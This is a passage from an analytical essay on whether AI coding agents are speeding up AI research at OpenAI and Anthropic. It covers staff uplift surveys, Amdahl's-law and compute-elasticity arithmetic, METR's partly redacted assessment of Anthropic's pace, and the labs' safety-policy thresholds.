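| Published November 2026 | 101 people in OpenAI's research organisation | What they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months | 40% of team headcount or 30% of team computing power (medians) |
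| Published November 2026 | 28 OpenAI researchers | The newest internal model, or a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model | 27 chose the newest model |

Anthropic's March poll asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extra work they took on only because it had become easy. Anthropic still expects the true gain was somewhat below 4x. It notes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR's research has found developers overestimating how much AI helps them.

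The October figure is even less reliable. It comes from METR's review of Anthropic and is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People had put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person does not mean that the whole company speeds up by the same amount. METR itself estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, far less than twelve times.

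METR had raised similar objections before. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Claude had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this claim, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

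METR also surveyed technical workers, who estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR (2026) found that its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had its 2025 trial of open-source developers in mind. Asking about value also tends to produce a smaller number than asking about output. A researcher who makes ten charts where she used to make one has produced ten times as much, but the nine extra charts may add very little value.

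OpenAI's trade-off question avoids asking people to estimate their own speed. If a team would give up a share *h* of its members to keep its agents, the remaining people with agents must be about as productive as the full team without them. Assuming that output is proportional to headcount,

implied uplift = 1 / (1 − *h*)

With *h* at 40 percent, the uplift is about 1.7 times. If doubling a large team raises its output by only about 40 percent, the uplift falls to about 1.3 times. Both figures are far below 4 and 12.

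The figure may be too low because respondents were reluctant to give up colleagues, even in a hypothetical, or because some assumed they could fall back on slightly older agents. But the question also made them think about everything their team does, including the work agents do badly, so it is probably a better way to estimate how much agents help a whole team than asking individuals how much faster they feel.

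According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first released model that OpenAI rates "High" for AI self-improvement. Under the 2025 version of the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches this level if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The 28 researchers in the poll were asked almost exactly this, and their answer was nearly unanimous. This is still well short of an Automated Coder, because it is much easier for a model to be preferred to one extra engineer than to all of a company's engineers.

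### What outsiders can check

The labs' records are most useful for tracking trends within one company, as long as the method stays the same. They are also more credible when they are unflattering. For example, OpenAI sells coding agents, yet it reported that the agents complete only a quarter of the inference coding tasks its staff give them. OpenAI has an interest in seeming open, because it wants governments to require such reports from every lab, but that doesn't give it a reason to invent low numbers.

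Nobody outside the labs can see the sessions behind the figures, or how often the classifier disagrees with a human expert. The labs are unlikely to publish the sessions because they contain confidential research.

Anthropic let METR, an outside group, work with its internal data from 12 August to 29 October, and gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the cuts included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

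Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would worsen the risks by helping other developers go faster. Naam thinks the public interest in the evidence outweighs these concerns. He calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon, and considers OpenAI the standard for openness.

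Outside experts could check the success rates under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the resulting number. Grading 400 randomly chosen sessions would let them estimate the true rate to within about 5 percentage points, which is enough to tell whether OpenAI's 46 percent is roughly right.

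## Why faster coding may not mean faster research

Even if outside experts confirmed OpenAI's success rates, the rates would not show how much faster its research was going, because researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for chips to run them and work out what the results mean. Sceptics think these tasks will limit the speed of research, however well agents can code.

### The limit set by unautomated work

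In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a calculation helps only in proportion to the time that part used to take. Amdahl's law, as engineers now call it, applies equally to a research project. If a share *f* of the work is coding and AI makes coding *s* times as fast, the coding takes *f*/*s* of the original time and everything else still takes 1 − *f*. So

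speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 60 of them coding. If AI makes coding 10 times faster, the coding takes 6 hours and the other work still takes 40. The project then takes 46 hours, which is about 2.2 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the other 40 hours would limit the speedup to 2.5 times.

If AI also makes the other work 1.5 times faster, the 40 hours shrink to about 27 and the whole project goes 3.1 times faster. A modest improvement in planning and analysis therefore speeds up the project more than making an already fast coder instantaneous. The 60 percent is only an illustration, and the maximum speedup from faster coding alone depends heavily on it. If coding were 90 percent of the job, that maximum would be 10 times.

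Faster coding changes which projects people do and how they do them. When code takes little effort to write, a researcher might test five versions of an idea instead of spending a day deciding which one to build. She may also take on projects she would never have started, as Sumner did when he moved Bun to Rust. Amdahl's law leaves out the value of this extra work because it assumes that people keep doing the same project in the same way.

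It also leaves out the work that agents create. If reviewing the agent's code adds 10 hours, the project takes 56 hours and the speedup falls from 2.2 times to 1.8 times. Running several projects at once doesn't remove the limit, because each still needs 40 hours of her attention. She can finish at most two and a half projects in the time one used to take.

### Computing power for experiments

Experiments also need chips. If a lab's chips are already busy, agents that write experiment code faster only make the queue longer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing power on experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a public model.

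How much this matters depends on whether labour can replace computing power. The relevant measure is again the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues estimated for AI's output and human effort. If the elasticity is below 1, the two are poor substitutes, and extra labour soon stops helping. Above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If labour *L* and experiment computing power *E* both start at 1 and have equal weight,

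research output = (½*L*^*r* + ½*E*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/elasticity

At an elasticity of 1, this becomes the square root of *L* × *E*. The table shows what happens if labour grows while computing power stays fixed.

| Elasticity | Output with 2 times the labour | With 10 times | With 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 30 |

Two of Cunningham's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried in 2025 to estimate the elasticity for AI research from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. One version of their analysis, which counts all the computing power available for research, suggests that the two are good substitutes. Another suggests that they are poor substitutes. It adjusts for the size of the largest models, because a lab with ten times as many chips and models ten times as large can run no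 more full-size experiments than before. Which version is better depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues call these results inconclusive. Past data can't easily settle the matter, probably because the three elasticities in the table give almost the same output when labour doubles but enormously different outputs when it grows a hundredfold. Staff numbers at leading labs have recently grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold, so nobody has yet seen labour grow far faster than computing power.

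Some delays would remain even with plenty of chips, because a large training run takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyses the "generation time", which is how long it takes for better AI to improve AI research and for that research to produce better AI. Growth can be faster than exponential even if the generation time doesn't shrink, but capabilities can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if it shrinks rapidly towards zero.

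Data could be another limit. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points out that AI can generate many mathematics problems and keep those whose answers pass a check, but learns much less efficiently than people do from scarce examples. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that most algorithmic progress makes better use of existing data. If so, data may not become a bottleneck.

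### Research taste

When chips are scarce, better research taste can make up for the shortage in a way that faster coding cannot. Suppose a lab has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month, and one in ten leads to an improvement. Faster coding would still leave it with ten improvements, but choosing experiments well enough that one in five succeeds would give it twenty.

The AI Futures Project builds this idea into its December 2025 model. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments a lab can run, and taste determines how valuable each one is on average:

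research effort = number of experiments × average value of an experiment

After AI has automated coding, progress can therefore keep accelerating if AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. The model assumes that taste will keep improving as AI becomes more capable, eventually beyond the human range. The group behind AI 2027 had also treated coding and research as separate steps. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland describes coding automation, full research automation and superintelligence as separate milestones in that scenario. But the scenario allowed only about a year to get from the first to the last, so most of the disagreement is about how long AI will take to acquire taste.

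Dan Schwarz, one of the FutureSearch forecasters who contributed to Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, gives a reason to expect a longer wait. Models learn from feedback, such as passing tests or human ratings. If a task takes a person six months, he argues, creating and checking the training examples for it may take nearly as long. This point about coding was FutureSearch's largest disagreement with the other forecasters. The problem is probably worse for research taste, because a lab may need a year to learn whether a research direction was good, and it can pursue only a few directions at full scale.

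Schwarz also notes that agents still need judgement when people set the research priorities, as they do in the Superhuman Coder definition. Even on a narrow job such as speeding up one piece of code, a team of agents has to decide which approach to try first, which agent does which part and how to combine the results.

### Karpathy, Marcus and LeCun

Some well-known sceptics, including Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, doubt that today's models could do original research at all. Karpathy said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that he had written nanochat largely by hand because agents kept misunderstanding its unusual design. He found models much weaker at code that nobody had written before, and a lot of research code is of this kind.

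Agents have improved since then, and Karpathy's own autoresearch loop has found speed-ups in nanochat. His complaint therefore seems less true of coding, but it still partly applies to new ideas, since most of what agents find in loops like his comes from adjusting existing settings.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks work well on cases similar to their training data and break down on unfamiliar ones. If he is right, research would be among the last things they master, because it aims to find what nobody has found yet. The lack of novelty in agents' solutions fits his argument, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests didn't invent anything new either.

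Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has a different objection. According to a blog post by jacobbrooke95 (2026), he left Meta in late 2025 and raised $1.03 billion for a new company, AMI Labs, on the view that language models are the wrong approach. He is pursuing "world models" instead, which learn to predict how the world around them changes. LeCun could accept every figure about coding agents and still expect the self-improvement loop to disappoint, because agents that speed up work on language models would only bring researchers to the limits of that approach sooner. Anthropic accepts that this is possible and says that getting past such a limit might require replacing the Transformer, the design behind all current frontier models.

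### The case that research is mostly engineering

Anthropic replies that "eureka" moments are rare in AI and often years apart. Between them, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which is work Claude does well. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, calls this work "meat and potatoes" engineering but acknowledges that no AI system has yet produced a breakthrough on the scale of the Transformer, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, similarly assumes in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that much of AI research is software engineering, including finding optimisations and designing and testing experiments.

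If they are right, the share of research that agents can't do is much smaller than 40 percent. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never develops good taste, its staff could spend most of their time setting direction, a single-digit percentage of the work, while Claude does the rest. If agents couldn't do 5 percent of the work, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup to 20 times.

However, the human share has to be measured before AI takes over the coding. Suppose agents in the 100-hour project write ten times as much code as a person would have. The other 40 hours of work still take 40 hours, so the original project can't go more than 2.5 times faster. But if the share is measured afterward, and the agents' code is counted by how long a person would take to write it, those 40 hours are only about 6 percent of the total (40 out of 640). That would wrongly imply a limit of 16 times.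 A small human share may mostly reflect how much extra code the agents write, in which case the gain depends on what that code is worth.

Anthropic's other reply is that taste may be just another skill that AI lacks for a time and then acquires, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. The rising scores in Anthropic's next-step test are some evidence for this, as is Claude Opus 5.5's efficient use of GPU time in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests. That efficiency also matters for the chip shortage, since a model that needs fewer experiments uses fewer chips.

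I find the comparison with jokes less convincing. The internet is full of jokes, and people can quickly tell whether an explanation of one makes sense. There are far fewer records of research decisions, labs keep many of them private, and the results of those decisions come slowly. Anthropic itself says it is "genuinely unclear" whether current training methods can produce this kind of judgement.

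Dwarkesh Patel thinks the feedback problem is smaller than it seems. In a passage in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous open problems within a few years. He argues that in both fields a program can check the answers, which lets a model practise thousands of times. He also estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because it would work about 10 times as fast and never stop.

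Checking a mathematical proof takes hardly any computing power, but AI research depends on experiments that need time and chips. Patel's 50-fold estimate covers only the researcher's own work, not those experiments. Even if the estimate is exactly right, the formula above gives only about 2 times the output at an elasticity of 0.5, and about 16 times at an elasticity of 2, when the number of chips is fixed.

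### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Even if AI speeds up research, the gain may not build on itself. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He accepts that AI is useful in research and expects it to become superhuman at tasks where a program can check the work, but he doubts its ability to do the messier jobs between those tasks.

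His main evidence is OpenAI's September report. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, agents succeeded without help 86 percent of the time. Their success rate fell to 80 percent at a task length of about 15 minutes, and that length was about the same in July as over the whole period from January. An agent doing research alone would have to complete long chains of such tasks. If each has an 80 percent chance of success and nobody corrects mistakes, a chain of ten succeeds only 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰).

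Real agents do better than this because they can notice some of their mistakes and try again. Progress also looks less flat with OpenAI's November figures than it did in September. The 80 percent length has barely moved, but by the rough estimate in the previous section, the 50 percent length more than doubled between March and October. An agent that finishes a two-hour task half the time is of little use on its own, but it can help a researcher a lot if she can quickly tell which attempts succeeded.

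Naam also argues that each further gain takes more effort than the last. Nathan Lambert makes a related argument in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, borrowing the term "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Models are getting better at every narrow task involved in building AI, but he expects the growing difficulty of improving such a complicated system to cancel much of the benefit.

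Cunningham and colleagues turn this dispute into a calculation. They define algorithmic efficiency as how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of capability. Better models help researchers improve efficiency, and greater efficiency produces better models. The strength of this loop is the product of three quantities:

loop strength = return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability

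The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which combines people, experiments and AI agents. If the product is above 1, progress can keep accelerating without growth in staff or chips from outside the loop.

With rough values for the other two quantities, the product passes 1 if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reported speed-ups that each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

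A loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up progress considerably. At 9 percent, its strength is about 0.6 (9/15). A gain of 1 percent from outside the loop, such as new chips, would lead to another 0.6 percent, then 0.36 percent, and so on. For any constant strength below 1, the total is

long-run multiplier = 1 / (1 − loop strength)

or 2.5 times the original gain at a strength of 0.6. Naam's range implies a strength of only 0.1 to 0.2 and a multiplier between 1.1 and 1.25. He credits Cunningham and colleagues' paper for the model behind his chart, so the difference presumably comes from the numbers he put into it. The two estimates agree that progress isn't about to run away, but they disagree about whether AI is already making a large difference.

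The 9 percent figure is uncertain because it relies on reported speed-ups, which METR's 2025 trial showed developers can greatly overestimate. If the reports are too high, the true loop would be weaker than the figure implies. But the effect could also be rising so quickly that past data understate it. In METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say the effect of capability on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link. They don't consider the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

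Cunningham and colleagues also think the loop could strengthen for a while and then stall. Suppose running a model involves two processes that each account for half the computation, and AI is good at improving only one. Making that one 10 times more efficient makes the whole only 1.8 times more efficient, by the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. They expect AI to help most where improvements are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs. A lab could therefore progress quickly while agents work through the easy parts, then slow down.

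### An observation that would separate the two sides

The two sides can agree on nearly every figure about coding agents and still disagree about what happens to research when labour becomes abundant but chips do not, so more such figures are unlikely to settle the argument. A lab could test this by giving comparable teams the same computing power for experiments but very different amounts of agent time, then counting the improvements each team contributed to the main training run over several months. If the teams with far more agent time produced about as many improvements as the others, the sceptics would be right that computing power is the bottleneck. A separate test could measure taste in choosing experiments directly by having agents choose half of them and staff choose the other half. The same agents would run all of the experiments, and judges would assess them without knowing who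 chose which.

Nobody outside the labs can run these tests, and there is little public data. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that there is no systematic reporting on how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or on how much of each model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. Cunningham and colleagues ask the labs to publish similar figures, as well as how much they spend on staff, experiments and AI agents, and how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing.

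The last of these would be most useful to outsiders if they could compare it with growth in spending. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That doesn't settle the question on its own because, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, critics attribute the gain to faster-growing spending on chips. If algorithmic efficiency started to grow much faster while staff and computing power grew at their usual rates, sceptics would have trouble explaining it.

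## Measurements of whether AI progress has sped up

To tell whether models are improving faster, researchers score old and new models on one scale and compare how quickly scores rose in different periods. The usual scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic and OpenAI keep their own versions. In November 2026, METR used Anthropic's version, along with internal data, to estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

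### From benchmark scores to a pace

No single benchmark covers several years of progress. Easy ones saturate, and hard ones give every early model a score near zero. Epoch AI gets round this by assuming that each model has one level of capability, *C*, that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

where *k* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. This is the same kind of S-shaped curve that METR fits to find a time horizon. Because Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, it can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models link them.

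A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. If *k* is 0.1, ten more points of capability raise the score to 73 percent, the next ten to 88 and the next ten to 95. Equal gains in capability add less and less to the score, so the index can rise steadily while results on any one benchmark flatten out.

A slope in the index becomes a pace when it is divided by an earlier slope:

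pace of progress = points gained per year now / points gained per year in the earlier period

Epoch AI estimates that the best score rises by about 14 points a year, and OpenAI puts its own rate at 16.4. A lab that steadily gained 14 points a year would have a pace of 1, even though its models improved every year, and it would have to gain 28 points a year to reach a pace of 2. The two estimates may not cover the same benchmarks or models, so the difference between them does not show that OpenAI is moving faster than the rest of the industry.

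The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make it much harder to argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. As thezvi acknowledges, one can argue this from Anthropic's released models alone. Outsiders can usually score only released models, and until recently nobody outside Anthropic had the scores of its unreleased ones.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

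METR spent 11 weeks on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which gave outsiders an unusually close look at a lab's research. According to thezvi, METR saw benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the agents' spending on them, and past data on algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning. It also saw data on the computing power used to train models, headcount, merged code, spending on AI agents and which staff had contributed to which advances. About 15 interviews with key staff covered an agreed range of subjects that excluded the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring AI R&D acceleration met METR often and helped with the analysis.

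Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and did in a few cases. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. The Indian Express reports that three of these models finished training between July and October 2026. METR dated them by the day most Anthropic employees could use them.

METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8.

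METR's overall judgement also draws on the interviews, surveys and internal metrics. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though some of the team disagreed. Those who reached this conclusion would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR had reason to expect a smaller speed-up, because each further improvement tends to be harder to find and progress has long depended on growth in computing power. Doubling the pace would therefore probably take a very large increase in some other input.

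### Other ways to analyse the same scores

The estimate of 1.9 depends on several choices that the confidence interval does not account for. According to Brinsa, the interval reflects uncertainty about each model's score but not about which models belong in the comparison.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
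| Other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Other labs' models included | 1.4 |
| Mythos Preview treated as a one-off jump (Toby Ord) | About 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

The widest range comes from varying the assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. An index can show that a new model solves tasks older models could not, but how much harder those tasks are has to be assumed. Solving them adds only a few points if they are slightly harder than earlier tasks, and many points if they are much harder. METR found that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the scores alone cannot show which is right. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts more weight on the fact that most of METR's reanalyses still gave a figure near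 2.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. One possible reason is that Anthropic's models improved unusually slowly before October 2025, which would make an ordinary rate afterwards look like a large acceleration. For example, if Anthropic gained 10 points a year before that date and 19 after it, its pace would be 1.9. If the industry had been gaining 13.6 points a year, the same 19 points would be a pace of 1.4 relative to the industry.

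METR accepts that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, and that the company may have been catching up. Anthropic may also have prepared its earlier models less for the benchmarks than its rivals did. In either case the recent improvement is real, but the 1.9 is weaker evidence of how fast the industry as a whole is now moving. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tested part of this with public data. He had expected to cast doubt on METR's result but wrote that he came away convinced.

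Toby Ord, a philosopher, objects that Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for the jump, he estimates the pace at about 1.4 times the old rate. Over the year after October 2025, the difference between 1.9 and 1.4 amounts to half a year of progress at the old rate, so the jump would have to be worth roughly six months for Ord to be right. If he is, later models should also fall behind the steeper line. The three unreleased models are the best test so far, and after seeing them METR found a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. But all three finished training within about four months, which is a short time for telling a new trend from the aftermath of a jump.

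Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the benchmark scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic let it publish. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Ord has refuted METR, but it also means that outsiders can test the conclusion only with evidence METR considers secondary.

The index also relies heavily on tasks that a program or another model can grade. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so progress on them could speed up while messier work improves at the old rate. METR lists this among the reasons its figure might be too high, but it also gives reasons the figure might be too low. Some growth rates seem to have increased further in recent months, and benchmark gains have sometimes lagged behind what models can do in practice. In mathematics, for example, scores have not risen much faster than before,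 although AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If a lab's training compute grew fourfold every year both before and after October 2025, for example, it would contribute to progress in both periods but could not explain why the later one was faster. The finding contradicts critics who attribute the speed-up to bigger training runs. However, labs also spend on chips for experiments and for running agents, and that spending might have grown faster.

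METR estimates that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the present acceleration, and describes the number as subjective and very uncertain. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, and AI caused 80 percent of the rise, then without AI

pace = 1 + 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 1.2

AI would therefore be making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2/1.2), less than the doubling in the headlines. Staff already used AI coding tools during the earlier period, in 2024 and 2025, so the comparison leaves out whatever those tools contributed.

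Most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent is redacted. Part of the published case is that the scores began to climb faster at about the time Claude became able to work on code for hours by itself. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Anthropic's staff reached no consensus on how much of the speed-up was due to AI. Their answers in Slack polls were much higher than METR's estimate, but METR gave them little weight.

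METR thinks that other causes, such as new staff, new data or a research breakthrough, probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. If AI's contribution kept growing and the other causes lasted, the scores should have curved upwards all year instead of settling on a steeper straight line. So either the other causes faded as AI's contribution grew, or the pace is still rising and a single average hides it. METR's evidence that some growth rates have increased further points towards the second explanation, but results from a few more models would make it much easier to tell which is right.

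People still direct nearly all of this work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting researchers, though they saw early signs of more independent contributions in several parts of training. By this account, research began to speed up well before AI could do it unaided, which supports the view that automating only part of the engineering can speed up progress.

METR also looked at whether a shortage of new algorithmic ideas, data, or computing power for training or experiments might stop further gains in the next 12 months. It saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in any of these. Sceptics who expect a chip shortage to hold back research soon would have predicted otherwise. But METR changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detail, and it is not confident in its present view. The absence of a bottleneck within a year is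 also weak evidence about what would happen if AI labour grew a hundredfold while the number of chips stayed much the same.

### The dispute over the redactions

Anthropic cut most of METR's best evidence from a full report of about 100 pages. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it. METR thinks the public now has to rely on its word "much more than would be ideal". METR's and Anthropic's researchers were often unsure how to interpret the evidence even though they could see all of it, so publishing it all might not have produced agreement.

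Some readers may question METR's independence, because it needs AI companies' cooperation to do this work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models. METR had publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report, which gives some reassurance.

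Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, defended the redactions, citing commercial harm and the risk of helping other developers go faster. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduced, he also wrote that METR had complete independence and that many of its conclusions match his own, including that AI is speeding up research by an amount that is hard to determine. He called the redactions a trade-off that Anthropic was still weighing, but thought it had made the right decision. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace.

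Naam called the redactions irresponsible. thezvi accepts some of them as necessary to get any report, but suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full version. Brinsa is more concerned about delay. An unreleased model can already be helping to build its successor while the public is still judging the model before it, so each month before disclosure leaves outsiders less time to respond.

McCandlish's argument is strongest for techniques, because a description of a better way to train models, if Anthropic has found one, could help a rival. It is weaker for totals, such as how much faster algorithmic efficiency is growing, because a rival would learn that something works but not what it is. That could still be useful to a rival, but OpenAI already publishes comparable totals for its agents. A legislature or regulator could also read the unredacted report in confidence, which would address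 his concern about rivals and make the public less dependent on METR.

### Anthropic's own estimates during 2026

Anthropic's figures changed a good deal over the year, partly because they answer different questions.

| When | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Staff survey on Mythos Preview | 4 times the output per person (median) |
| August 2026 | Risk report, public version | Research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
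| August 2026 | Risk report, private version | Just under 2, and plausibly above it |
| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 system card | Pace at least 1.5 times |
| Autumn 2026 | Haiku 5.5 system card | Pace about 1.7 times |
| November 2026 | METR, using Anthropic's index | Pace 1.9 times |

METR's figure is 1.9, compared with 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card, the testing and safety document that the company published with the model. According to Infobae, METR attributes the difference to having included newer, unreleased models.

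The survey figure of 4 measures labour uplift, and a lab's pace should rise by less than that because research also needs computing power. Under the formula for research output given earlier, with an elasticity of 1 and equal weights, four times the labour and the same computing power would double output (√4 = 2), so an uplift of 4 would be compatible with a pace of 2.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a demanding definition of a 4x uplift, in which AI is as useful as letting every technical employee work four hours for each hour they work now, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post describes an uplift of this kind as very unlikely.

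Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its engineers merge 8 times as much code. He argues that if each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done under all the standard economic models he tried. For example, if coding and all other work contribute equally, so that output is proportional to the square root of their product, 8 times the code with no change in the rest would give √8, or about 2.8 times the output. If half of the code were padding, output would double. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

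Anthropic's August risk report, which covers February to July, matters most for policy. Its public version described research as significantly faster with AI. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic did not yet believe that research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2x overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2", though the latter is accurate.

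The public version still rated the risk from automated research as "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic seemed less convinced of this than before, because its best tests of research tasks had saturated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

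### The companies' thresholds for AI research

Both companies' safety policies promise stronger precautions once AI reaches certain levels of research ability. Anthropic's February risk report focused on whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. METR objected that this overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. The early-warning threshold that now matters is based on the pace of progress, which was also the focus of the August report's argument. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic reaches this threshold when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

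The answer depends on what the doubling is measured against. If the comparison is with Anthropic's earlier pace, METR's central estimate of 2 puts the company right at the line. If it is with the pace Anthropic would have now without AI, METR's figures imply about 1.7. With AI responsible for 80 percent of the acceleration, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one before AI alone had doubled it:

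2.7 / (1 + 0.2 × 1.7) ≈ 2

That is near the top of the range that would not surprise METR. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment together with Anthropic's policy and concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold.

According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic has since agreed in its latest share sale filing that it crossed the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. The company says it is evaluating the implications but has not announced what will change. This public statement came about three months after the private figure of 1.97.

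OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses different criteria. Its "High" rating, which GPT-6.2 Astra reportedly received, is a judgement about how much a model helps each researcher. In the policy's 2025 version, a model is "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3.

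| Threshold | What it measures | Level required |
|---|---|---|
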